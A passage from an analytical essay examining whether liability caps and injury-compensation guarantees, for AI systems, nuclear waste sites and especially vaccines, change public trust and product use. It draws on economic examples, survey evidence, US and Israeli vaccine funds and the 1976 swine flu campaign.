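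Insurance would fix the shortfall, but these firms have little desire to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise have borne.

Governments can make insurance compulsory. A company that has to pay a premium equal to the expected harm will build a plant only if it is worth building. Whether it will also run the plant carefully depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. Shavell imagines a company worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company gains nothing by training them better. Without insurance, it would at least risk losing its own $200 million. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*.

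The alternatives also have drawbacks. A rule that admits only rich firms shuts out smaller ones that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Safety regulation can force firms to take precautions but, like a negligence rule, doesn't stop too many firms from entering the business. A public fund can pay victims what the firm can't, and it may be the only way to give them good reason to expect payment. But it doesn't correct the firm's incentives unless the firm pays into it according to risk. A fund can also run out of money, as some that protected depositors did in the 1920s.

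### Careless users

Moral hazard among users is hard to measure, because a change in the law usually changes the maker's behaviour too. Helland and Tabarrok used the 1994 aircraft law to get around this problem. A manufacturer could not redesign a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, so any change in the accident rate when a plane reached that age had to come mostly from its owners and pilots.

Those who lost the right to sue became more careful, wearing seat belts more often and filing more flight plans. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution summary of the final version of the research, puts the fall in the probability of an accident at about 13.6 per cent. In this case, a liability shield made flying safer. The method makes this finding convincing, but it leaves out how manufacturers of new planes might respond to knowing that their liability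 will end after 18 years.

User carelessness can be costly even when the maker funds the guarantee. Suppose the 1,000 buyers in the earlier example can halve the expected harm, from $40 to $20, by taking precautions that cost them $5 in time and trouble. If they bear the harm themselves and know the risk, they take the precautions, each use costs them $25 above the ordinary price, and 750 people buy. Under a full guarantee, if the maker can't check whether users take the precautions, nobody does. The price then rises by $40, only 600 people buy, and society is about $10,000 worse off than with no guarantee.

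How much this matters depends on how much control users have. A pilot has a lot, while someone receiving a vaccine has almost none. Users of AI systems fall somewhere between, since they can check an answer before acting on it. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, holding the developer liable discourages this checking but gives the developer a reason to make the system more accurate. Once the technology is good enough, checking matters less and developer liability becomes the better rule in the model.

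### Is an acceptable risk the same as a trustworthy product?

Some critics object less to overuse than to how governments talk about trust. In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that prohibits some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. The Commission wanted more people to use AI and had named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023) that the proposal conflated whether an AI system is trustworthy with whether its remaining risks are acceptable.

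One of their reasons is that, under the proposal, developers would mostly judge for themselves whether their systems' risks were acceptable, though they have a commercial interest in the answer. Outside auditors would check some systems, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Laux and colleagues also think that institutions have to keep establishing trustworthiness through controls, communication and the chance to hold somebody to account, because nobody can settle it once, before a product goes on sale.

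Laux and colleagues also warn that trust can be manipulated. They point to studies in which people trust an automated decision more when told that a human is involved, and note that this could happen even if the human has almost no influence on the result. Trust gained that way would be a clear case of manufactured trust.

They admit that their evidence on what the Act itself would do is thin. They reviewed research on AI in public services, and none of the experiments and surveys they examined had participants from the EU. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more sympathetic to the law. It argues that ordinary people can't inspect an AI system, so they need a substitute, which the Act supplies through risk categories and certification overseen by regulators. This seems a fair defence provided that regulators withdraw the certificate when a system gets worse,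 because a certificate that is never withdrawn works like the token human.

The AI Act does not promise anyone compensation, but the objection applies to compensation guarantees as well. A government that sets up a fund has usually decided that a technology's benefits justify some injuries. That may be a sensible decision, but it does not show that the technology is safe. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for people harmed in "regulatory sandboxes", where firms test new AI products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Tran argues mainly that relaxed rules make it harder for victims to prove fault, and that a state which arranges the experiment shares responsibility for it. These are good reasons to pay people. Tran also hopes that the fund would strengthen public trust, but that is a good aim only if the public understands that the fund is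 not proof of safety.

### Buying acceptance openly

A promise to pay need not manufacture trust in the technology it covers. Suppose a town accepts a waste plant in return for lower taxes and a written promise to compensate anyone it harms. The residents know the plant is risky and have decided the deal is worth it, so nobody has tricked them into believing it is safe. They can trust the promise without trusting the plant. Laux and colleagues themselves accept that contracts and audits, backed by sanctions, can enforce trustworthiness.

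Companies make similar offers to customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material generated by its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this indemnity could encourage people to use the software and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, because Microsoft would bear the cost. A customer who signs up because of the indemnity has understood the offer correctly.

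The reply works when the people who accept the risk also bear it and have an accurate idea of its size. The residents of the town can't accept it on behalf of the next town downstream. Openness also doesn't prevent overuse. In the example of the 1,000 buyers, taxpayers could announce the true risk on every box and everyone would still buy the product, because buyers would pay the same amount. The loss would still be $8,000, and the taxpayers would have to cover $40,000 of expected claims.

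## The view that liability rules move companies more than the public

Both views so far assume that people know about the promise. Buyers on the food app saw its free insurance on their screens, but a liability cap or a no-fault fund is usually set out in a statute that ordinary users have little reason to read. On a third view, most people never hear of these rules, so their trust hardly changes. Company lawyers, insurers and lenders do read them, and on this view the rules mainly affect whether firms are willing to make, insure or finance the technology.

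### Staying in the market

Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from a product before it pays any claims. It expects to pay $2 million a year in ordinary claims and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would bring a $10 billion judgment. The disaster risk costs the firm $10 million a year on average, so it expects to lose $7 million a year and leaves the market. If a law caps its liability for a disaster at $1 billion, it expects to gain $2 million a year and stays.

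| Expected amounts per year, if the firm operates | Full liability | $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before claims | $5 million | $5 million |
| Ordinary claims | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Disaster costs paid by the firm | −$10 million | −$1 million |
| **Result for the firm** | **−$7 million** | **+$2 million** |
| Disaster costs left to victims or taxpayers | $0 | −$9 million |
| **Result for everyone, before wider benefits** | **−$7 million** | **−$7 million** |

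The cap moves $9 million a year of expected harm from the firm to other people but doesn't make a disaster rarer or smaller, so the last line is the same in both columns. Society therefore gains from keeping the firm in business only if the product brings more than $7 million a year in benefits that the firm doesn't receive.

Vaccines can meet this condition fairly easily. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, who pay nothing for that protection. If the firm sells 2 million doses a year, the protection of others has to be worth only $3.50 a dose.

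The benefits of a chainsaw go mostly to the person who buys it. A firm that sells 100,000 saws a year could cover its losses by charging $70 more for each. If buyers will pay that, the firm doesn't need a liability cap, and if they won't, the saws are probably not worth their full cost. They could still be worth it, because some buyers would have paid far more than the price, and a firm that charges everyone the same can't collect the difference. But those buyers lose out only if nobody else sells a similar saw.

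Even for a vaccine, the government could keep the firm in business without a cap by paying it a little over $7 million a year and leaving it fully liable. Suppose a safety programme costing $3 million a year would halve the chance of a disaster. The programme would cut a fully liable firm's expected liability by $5 million a year, but it would save a firm with the cap only $500,000, so the capped firm would not run it. The drawback of the subsidy is that somebody must still be able to pay $10 billion after a disaster.

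A cap also lets riskier firms stay in the market. After ordinary claims, the firm has $3 million a year left, so under full liability it stays only if its yearly chance of a disaster is below 3 in 10,000. With the cap, it stays if that chance is below 3 in 1,000. A capped firm with a 1-in-400 chance would expect to make $500,000 a year while causing $25 million a year in expected disaster losses.

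These figures hold only if the judgment equals the harm and the firm can pay it. If courts would award $10 billion for a disaster that did $4 billion of damage, the wider benefits would have to exceed only $1 million a year, so people who think courts overpay victims have a better case for a cap. A firm with assets of $1 billion cannot be made to pay more than that, and would stay in the market with or without the cap. The example therefore fits a large company with a risky sideline better than a start-up.

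A start-up may still need a cap to buy insurance. An insurer that can't estimate the chance of a disaster may refuse to offer unlimited cover, but under a $1 billion cap it knows the most it can lose. If the insurer charged twice the expected loss, the premium would be $2 million and the firm would still make $1 million a year.

Firms sometimes behave as this view predicts. Several American vaccine makers left the market as lawsuits mounted, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court accepted a finding that Duke Power would probably have been unable to complete its nuclear plants without a liability cap. When a cap keeps a product on sale, more people use it than otherwise would, even if nobody thinks it is safer. Someone who only counted users could easily mistake this extra use for manufactured trust.

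### Why would a safe product need a shield?

People who do hear about a liability shield may trust the product less, because they may wonder why the maker of a safe product would need protection from lawsuits. Grossman's argument about warranties partly supports this suspicion.

Makers of safe products also want to avoid lawsuits, so lobbying for a liability shield is only weak evidence that a product is dangerous. Suppose someone thinks that one new product in ten is dangerous, and that 80 per cent of the makers of dangerous products would lobby for a shield, compared with 50 per cent of the makers of safe ones. Among 100 products, 8 dangerous and 45 safe ones would then have makers who lobby. Learning that a maker has lobbied should therefore raise this person's estimate of the chance that its product is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. A shield that a legislature gives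 to a whole industry is even weaker evidence about any one firm in it.

A better reason for doubt is that a liability shield may make the product less safe in future, because its maker has less to lose from an accident. People would be right to trust the product less for this reason. How much less depends on how far regulation and concern for its reputation would still restrain the maker.

Ignorance of the law also limits this effect. People can't be reassured by an injury fund or alarmed by a liability shield they have never heard of. The shield may become better known than the fund, though, because opponents of a product have good reason to publicise its maker's legal protection, while a government that advertises an injury fund has to talk about injuries.

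### Payments read as warnings

An offer of money can also put people off. The best-known evidence is a survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), summarised in Frey and Jegen's *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000). In spring 1993, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss region under consideration for a nuclear waste repository whether they would allow one in their own community. Of those asked, 50.8 per cent agreed and 44.9 per cent were opposed.

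The researchers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. They offered 2,500 Swiss francs per person per year to 117 people, 5,000 to 102 and 7,500 to 86. Support fell to 24.6 per cent. The sums were large compared with the median household income in the survey, 5,250 francs a month, but the size of the offer made no significant difference to support.

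Frey and Jegen argue that payment crowds out other motives. In their view, some residents were willing to accept the repository as a civic duty but stopped seeing it that way once they were offered money. Residents might also have taken the payment as a sign of danger, but then one would expect larger offers to have reduced support further. The survey measured what people said about a hypothetical choice, and the same people answered both versions, so some may have reacted to the contrast.

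Surveys elsewhere found weaker effects. Frey and Jegen also describe a study of 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania, where the developer of a radioactive waste site offered jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices, and no township volunteered. Tripling the cash made supervisors 11 percentage points less willing to support the site, but the drop was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the extra public support supervisors expected the money to win. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents and a national sample of 1,201. Annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local site. Residents' willingness to accept one depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of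 Energy to run it safely.

Medical trials give a clearer view of how people interpret payment. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments from 2007 and 2008 in which people from an online national sample or a north-eastern US city read descriptions of research studies that paid different amounts. In one design, the study involved either drawing blood or stimulating the brain with magnets, and paid $25, $100 or $1,000. Higher pay made people more willing to take part, but they also thought the study riskier and spent longer reading about the risks. One of the researchers, George Loewenstein, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* that, conversely, "people assume that studies that don't pay much aren't risky."

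Some volunteers in real trials reason the same way. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* quotes one who said, "The more they pay you, presumably the riskier it is." This inference is often wrong, because trials are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience, not risk. But it has some basis, since about a third of the research institutes in a survey cited by *When money talks* said they considered expected risk when setting pay.

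Later experiments only partly support Cryder and colleagues. Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking ‘crowd out’ risk-information processing?*, told 275 staff, students and alumni of London universities that they were joining a trial of a memory pill, and offered them nothing, £25 or £1,000 on top of travel expenses. The £1,000 offer raised willingness to take the pill from 67 to 84 per cent, and average time on the page about side effects rose from 38 to 304 seconds. But people offered more money didn't rate the pill as riskier or know more about its side effects. When participants also had to remember a five-digit number, the offer of money shortened their reading time instead, so distracted people may not take a payment as a warning of risk.

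Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, asked 483 people online about an imaginary trial of an Ebola vaccine. People told that the trial paid $10,000 expected 237 of every 1,000 volunteers to suffer side effects, while people told that it paid $500 expected 170. These figures exclude the highest and lowest tenth of answers in each group, as the researchers had planned in advance. With all answers included, there was no good evidence of a difference. Participants were also more willing to approve the higher-paying trial, so any extra danger they saw in it did not outweigh the money.

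These studies all tested payments for taking part. None tested compensation after an injury, which could lead people to a different conclusion. Someone who offers every volunteer $10,000 probably expects them to need persuading, and may know of a risk that would put them off. A promise to pay every injured user can instead signal safety, as in the chainsaw example. People seem able to distinguish the two kinds of payment. *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) discusses a study by Grimwade and colleagues on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, in which members of the public favoured both higher pay for riskier trials and separate compensation for lasting harm.

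People's tendency to draw conclusions from an offer of money, as well as considering the amount, probably does carry over. Readers of a leaflet promising compensation for brain damage can infer that brain damage is possible, which some of them will not have thought of before.

### Being hurt by the thing that was meant to help

People also seem to care about how harm happens. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States in which people were offered a gamble whose outcome depended either on chance or on another person's choice. The payoffs and probabilities were the same, but people were less willing to take the risk when another person could let them down.

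A similar reluctance affects products that people buy for protection. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 drivers in serious crashes die with one kind of airbag, while 101 die with a more powerful one, including one killed by the airbag itself. The second is plainly the better choice, yet Gershoff and Koehler (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people tend to accept less protection overall to avoid a small chance that the safety product itself will harm them. They give vaccines that cause disease as another example. Betrayal aversion here means the dislike of being hurt by something that was meant to protect you.

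Alsharawy, Dwibedi and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion*, looked for betrayal aversion in decisions about vaccination. In March 2021 they gave invented scenarios to 888 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. More than a third were averse to betrayal, which lowered acceptance of a vaccine by 8 to 26 per cent, depending on who betrayed them. The drop was largest when it was scientists or the government. The usual questionnaires on vaccine hesitancy did not detect this aversion, and a persuasive message that worked in other respects did not reduce it. The scenarios were imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many people would refuse a real vaccine.

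Betrayal aversion may partly explain why a compensation guarantee reassures some people less than its monetary value would suggest. A fund can pay an injured person's bills, but the injury still came from something they had relied on. If the government both recommended the vaccine and runs the fund, the payment comes from the party that let them down.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that a lawsuit at least makes the maker answer for the harm. People who are averse to betrayal might therefore care more about losing the right to sue than about gaining a payment. This is a conjecture, since Alsharawy and colleagues' findings concern betrayal and not compensation, but it could be tested. If it is right, a fund that left the right to sue intact, as the British vaccine payment does, would reassure these people more than an equally generous fund that also shielded the maker from lawsuits.

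## Vaccine injury funds: do people accept vaccines because they would be compensated?

Germany set up the first scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines in 1961, and at least 19 countries now have one, according to *The Model of "Informed Refusal" for Vaccination*. Despite this long history, there is little good evidence on whether guaranteed compensation makes people more willing to be vaccinated. Most of it comes from the United States, where Congress created a no-fault fund and a liability shield in the same Act.

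### The American bargain of 1986

When lawsuits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine multiplied in the early 1980s, some makers stopped selling it. Supplies ran short, there were calls for rationing, prices shot up and research on new vaccines came under threat, according to a 2006 account of the episode that Bhuiya, Waddell and colleagues (2020) summarise in *COVID-19 Rapid Evidence Profile #22*. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which works like this:

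1. Someone who thinks a vaccine injured them or their child files a claim against the federal government, not the maker. Officials called special masters decide it, and the law professor Dorit Reiss explains how their procedure differs from an ordinary civil court's (Reiss (2026), in *Vaccine injury compensation program*).
2. The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. An official table lists vaccines, injuries and time limits. If a patient goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the law presumes that the shot caused it. For an injury that is not on the table, the claimant has to prove the cause.
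3. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer too, even if the claim fails.
4. The money comes from a tax on vaccines of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. This adds 75 cents to the price of a flu shot and $2.25 to a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot.
5. A claimant who loses, or who thinks the award too small, can then sue the maker, but on narrow grounds. Makers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this rules out any claim that the maker should have designed a safer vaccine. A patient injured by a contaminated batch can still sue.

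*US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the fund has awarded roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988, and that the table now lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. More than 28,000 claims have been filed, and the average award is about $400,000. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* reports just over 10,000 paid claims against more than 5 billion doses between 2006 and 2023. That is about two per million doses, although the agency that runs the fund puts the rate at about one.

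On these figures, the guarantee is worth 40 to 80 cents a dose to the average family, less than the bus fare to the clinic. If the fund changes many decisions, families must either care far more about the worst case than its probability would suggest, or infer something about safety from the promise of compensation.

The fund gives families a sound reason to expect payment for an injury, but almost no evidence about a vaccine's safety. Congress originally taxed each vaccine according to its risk, at $4.56 for a dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. In 1997 it switched to the flat rate. A maker whose vaccine injures more people no longer pays a higher tax, so the promise of compensation would look the same if vaccines became more dangerous. Regulators, reputation and the remaining lawsuits still give makers reasons to be careful.

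### A stricter programme for emergencies

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate American scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers vaccines and drugs used in declared emergencies. It gives manufacturers more protection from liability than the main vaccine injury program does, but gives injured people less assurance of compensation.

| | Routine vaccine fund | Emergency programme |
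|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeal to the courts | Health department officials, with no appeal to the courts |
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptom, or two from a death | One year from the vaccination |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyer's fees | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Suing the maker | Possible afterwards, on narrow grounds | Only for wilful misconduct |
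| Claims paid | About 12,300 of more than 28,000 | 51 of more than 10,000 by June 2024, with most of the rest undecided |

By June 2024 officials had found 92 claims eligible and paid nearly $6.5 million on 51 of them, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. Of that, $6.1 million was for deaths and serious injuries from the H1N1 flu vaccine of 2009. The programme pays only the costs that other insurers don't cover, so some awards are very small. HRSA (2025), the agency that runs both schemes, lists a payment of $30.93 to someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

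About four in five Americans nevertheless took at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Many of them feared the disease and some had employers who required vaccination, so this is weak evidence of how much a better fund would have raised uptake. But people don't need a generous guarantee of compensation to accept a new vaccine.

### Does a fund raise vaccination?

*First Do No Harm* (2021) argues that injury funds should make people less hesitant about vaccines, because the community shares the cost of any injuries. Few people have tested this prediction.

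In October 2020, Bhuiya and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada spent a day and a half searching for studies that tested whether compensation funds make people more willing to be vaccinated. They found three highly relevant studies, all about the American fund. They excluded 55 other documents, most of which described compensation schemes or argued for them without measuring any effect on vaccination.

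The 2006 account of the liability crisis is the most favourable to the fund, crediting it with steadying the market after 1988 and citing high immunisation rates, stable prices and a growing number of vaccines in development. However, it has no comparison group, and the government made other changes over the same period, such as giving free vaccines to uninsured and poor children from 1994. Even if the fund deserves the credit, the explanation given is that manufacturers kept supplying vaccines, not that parents felt reassured.

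The second study, *A Threat- and Efficacy-Based Framework to Understand Confidence in Vaccines* (2013), is a conceptual paper that does not test whether an injury fund makes anyone more likely to vaccinate. It uses a general theory of how people respond to threats to explain public health workers' confidence in vaccines, and suggests how to train these workers. Bhuiya and colleagues nevertheless summarize it as attributing greater confidence among them to legal protections.

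The third, from 1998, reports advice to a federal committee on whether to add adult flu and pneumonia vaccines to the fund. Staff reviewed lawsuits and injury reports and consulted interested groups. They found few lawsuits, no evidence that the change would lead more adults to get vaccinated, and no agreement that it was needed. In 1996 the committee decided against recommending it. The staff were forecasting the effect on vaccination, not testing it in an experiment. The fund added flu vaccine in 2005, but a severe shortage the previous winter would distort any simple comparison of flu vaccination before and after.

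Bhuiya and colleagues also list a 1998 survey of 1,236 American physicians who treated children. The survey found that 85 per cent knew about the fund, but only 41 per cent of those who knew thought it gave them a high level of protection from lawsuits. Doctors who worried less about being sued were more likely to press argumentative parents to vaccinate, but knowing about the fund made no difference. So fear of lawsuits may well affect vaccination by changing what doctors tell parents, but the fund had apparently done little to reduce that fear.

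#### Later studies

In *Parental preferences for a mandatory vaccination scheme in England*, Smith and Carter (2022) tested compensation more directly with a choice experiment. They repeatedly asked 1,001 parents of young children to choose between two invented compulsory vaccination schemes, to work out how much each feature mattered to them. The schemes differed in six ways, including whether the government would compensate children who suffered very rare, very severe side effects. About 66 per cent of parents preferred schemes with compensation. Compensation accounted for 18 per cent of the weight in their choices, behind payments for vaccinating (31 per cent) and penalties for not doing so (25 per cent).

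This shows that parents like compensation, but not that it would lead them to vaccinate. Every scheme was compulsory, and 817 of the parents already had a fully vaccinated child. The wording also made it impossible to tell whether parents took compensation as a warning, as people may have done with payments in medical trials, because every parent was told about severe side effects. Even the descriptions of schemes without compensation mentioned them, and said that compensation wasn't offered because these were rare.

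*Vaccine Hesitancy Among Caregivers in China* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,497 people caring for young children in Chongqing, gives more encouraging results for supporters of funds. It measured hesitancy on a ten-question scale, and the average score was 23.2. After adjusting for income, knowledge of side effects and other factors, people who knew more about compensation scored about 2 points lower. This is about half a standard deviation, which is not trivial. People who distrusted the compensation system scored 1.4 points higher.

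But Xu and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. People who already favour vaccines may listen more closely at the clinic and so learn about compensation, and people who distrust the health authorities probably distrust both their vaccines and their promises to pay. Coverage with the free standard vaccines was above 90 per cent anyway, while some vaccines that families had to buy reached only about half of children. Price seems a better explanation for that gap than compensation.

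Two more recent choice experiments, *Influenza Vaccination Preferences Among Adults Aged 60 Years and Older* (2026), from Beijing, and *Individual Preferences for Influenza Vaccine in Iran* (2026), each varied seven features of a flu vaccine or its delivery, but neither included compensation for injuries. The Iranian experiment varied the risk of severe side effects among 1, 10 and 100 in a million, so adding a compensation guarantee would have shown whether people who expect payment give less weight to that risk, as critics of guarantees believe. Experiments on whether a maker's legal immunity puts people off a vaccine seem to be even scarcer, although opponents of vaccination often mention that immunity.

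### A law that promised payment and rarely delivered it

Israel passed its Vaccine Injury Compensation Law in 1989, after courts dismissed claims by injured children and urged the legislature to act. The law's sponsors wanted to help the injured quickly and to keep vaccination rates high by assuring parents of payment. In *Vaccine injury compensation*, Kamin-Friedman and Davidovitch (2021) studied parliamentary records and judgments and interviewed 13 people, including lawyers, doctors, a retired judge and families who had made claims. They concluded that the law had achieved neither aim.

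A committee of a judge and two doctors decides claims. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but they do have to prove by scientific standards that the vaccine caused the injury, and there is no American-style table. Up to 2021 the committee had made no awards. Some families received settlements on condition that they confirmed in writing that the payment did not mean the state accepted that the vaccine was to blame. In the United States, between 32 and 46 per cent of claims over several common childhood vaccines led to payment.

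Claimants met other obstacles too:

- Lawyers for the government's insurer argued against them, so families felt they had to hire lawyers and medical experts of their own.
- The law pays fixed sums for permanent disability only, with nothing for lost work, medical treatment or an injury that heals.
- Adults have only three years from the vaccination to claim.
- Anyone who claims under the law gives up the right to sue.

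One parent described this last rule as a way of silencing people. That complaint doesn't apply to the British payment, because families can take it and still go to court.

Kamin-Friedman and Davidovitch argue that these obstacles could undermine public trust, but 13 interviews can't show that they did. They also say that nobody has proved that compensation laws raise vaccination. The law's history gives a small reason to doubt that they do. Before the law passed, the bill's explanatory notes described Israel's vaccination coverage as among the best in the world, so parents there were evidently vaccinating their children without a compensation guarantee.

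### Why childhood vaccines can't show overuse

Even strong evidence that a fund increased vaccination would not settle the dispute about manufactured trust. Suppose a dose costs a family $30 in lost wages and trouble, gives their own child protection worth $25, and gives other people protection worth $40. The tax and the expected harm add a dollar, so the total cost is about $31 and the benefit is $65. The dose is clearly worth giving, but a family that considers only its own child will refuse it.

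A fund that persuaded this family to vaccinate would bring use closer to the warranted level, even if it reassured them without informing them about the vaccine. For well-tested vaccines against infectious diseases, too little use is the usual problem, and measles has been spreading again in the United States since 2025 as immunisation rates fall. A case of overuse would have to involve a vaccine with doubtful benefits whose injuries somebody had promised to cover.

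### Swine flu, 1976

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 fits that description best. In January that year, before anyone had heard of the new virus, Bruce Dull of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) warned that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business, according to the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). The CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. Sencer and Millar, both CDC officials at the time, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that a member of the Surgeon General's staff sent the proposal back with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem".

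In February 1976, a flu virus thought to resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford soon announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. By summer the vaccine makers could not get insurance. The insurers thought the medical risk was small, but they feared baseless lawsuits in numbers they could not estimate. According to *Legislation*, a chapter by Neustadt and Fineberg, the insurers first asked for three or four times the usual rate, then failed to find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per maker, and finally said on 30 July that they could not offer cover on any terms. Meanwhile, 100 million doses sat in vats because the makers would not bottle them.

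Two days later, reports emerged of a deadly lung disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. It turned out not to be flu, but by then Congress was in a hurry. On 12 August, Ford signed a law under which injured people would claim against the federal government, which could then recover money from anyone in the programme who had been careless. In *Gaul v. United States* (1984), a federal court said the law's purpose was to encourage companies to supply the vaccine.

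It certainly did that. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and by 16 December more than 40 million people had received the shot, twice as many as had ever been vaccinated against flu in one season. There is much less reason to think that the government's promise persuaded them to come forward. *Starting and Stopping*, the book's next chapter, gives the share of adults vaccinated in different places:

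| Place | Adults vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Delaware | About 80% |
| Minnesota | Nearly two-thirds of those eligible |
| Pittsburgh | Nearly 43% |
| San Antonio | Nearly one-third |
| Philadelphia | 23% |
| Houston | 10% |

Everyone in these places had the same right to compensation, so that right can't explain why one Texan city vaccinated three times the share of adults that another did. Neustadt and Fineberg, who admit that their evidence is thin, suggest that the difference depended on whether vaccine and consent forms arrived, how residents felt about mass vaccination, how competent the local health department was, and whether somebody in charge believed in the threat. The promise of compensation may still have raised vaccination a little everywhere, but nobody measured that.

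It didn't stop people from worrying about safety, either. On 11 October three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but nine states suspended their programmes for a few days. Polls then showed a gradual fall in the number of people who intended to get the shot, even though the right to compensation had not changed.

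Sencer and Millar think that the makers' demand for protection made matters worse, because the public took it to mean "There's something wrong with this vaccine." This is plausible, since people may be suspicious of any liability shield. But Sencer ran the CDC during the campaign and lost the job soon after it ended, so he had reason to blame the makers, and the article offers no polling to support the claim. A Gallup poll on 31 August, soon after the law passed, found that 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the programme and 53 per cent intended to take part. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is impossible to tell how the insurance dispute affected people's intention to take part.

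#### Did too many people get the shot?

No pandemic came, so in hindsight the more than 40 million people who were vaccinated had accepted a small risk for no benefit. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome in vaccinated people, and early figures suggested it was about seven times as common in them as in unvaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports the usual estimate of one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 cases.

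Whether using the vaccine was warranted depends on what people could have known in advance. Suppose one case in 20 was fatal, so the shot killed one person in 2 million. Suppose also that a pandemic would have killed one unvaccinated person in 2,000, roughly as those of 1957 and 1968 did, and that the shot would have halved the risk. In a pandemic, the shot would then have saved one life for every 4,000 people vaccinated, so it could be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 500. Counting the money spent and the people who survived paralysis would raise that threshold, but in March 1976 few experts would have put the chance as low as 1 in 500.

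By autumn it was much harder to say whether the shot was worth having. Most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week, as the virus failed to appear anywhere. Yet in July, when Ford asked whether the assumptions about the disease had changed, the health official Theodore Cooper told him that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". Weekly vaccinations rose to 6.4 million in the second week of November, though only one case of swine flu was found in the country that season. Late deliveries and slow preparations by the states account for much of that rise, but many of the people vaccinated then probably got a shot that was no longer worth having.

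So this is plausibly a case of overuse, although the compensation guarantee seems to have caused it only indirectly. The guarantee put the vaccine on the market, as the third view would predict. People then queued for it because the government told them a pandemic might be coming and never told them that this was becoming less likely.

People who did count on compensation had a long wait. *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, by Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims seeking about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11, for a total of $36,600. *Gaul v. United States* was still in court in 1984.

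### When payments become evidence against vaccines

Some vaccines injure a few people, and the $5 billion that the American fund has paid out is some evidence of this. Opponents of vaccination often cite that sum as proof that vaccines are dangerous, but the fund also pays people whom a vaccine did not injure, partly by design. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

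The injury table can have the same effect. After the Pittsburgh deaths, Millar estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. If a fund presumed that any death on the day of a flu shot was due to the shot, it would pay 10 to 12 families for every 100,000 people vaccinated in that age group, even if the vaccine were harmless. The real table is far more selective, but it is deliberately generous so that families don't have to fight over what caused an injury, as they do in Israel.

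Many people would struggle to make this correction. In Chongqing, 90 per cent of caregivers knew the basic facts about bad reactions after vaccination, but only 26 per cent understood that an illness can follow a vaccine by coincidence. Mistrust based on counting payouts has the same defect as manufactured trust, because it would persist even if vaccines became safer.

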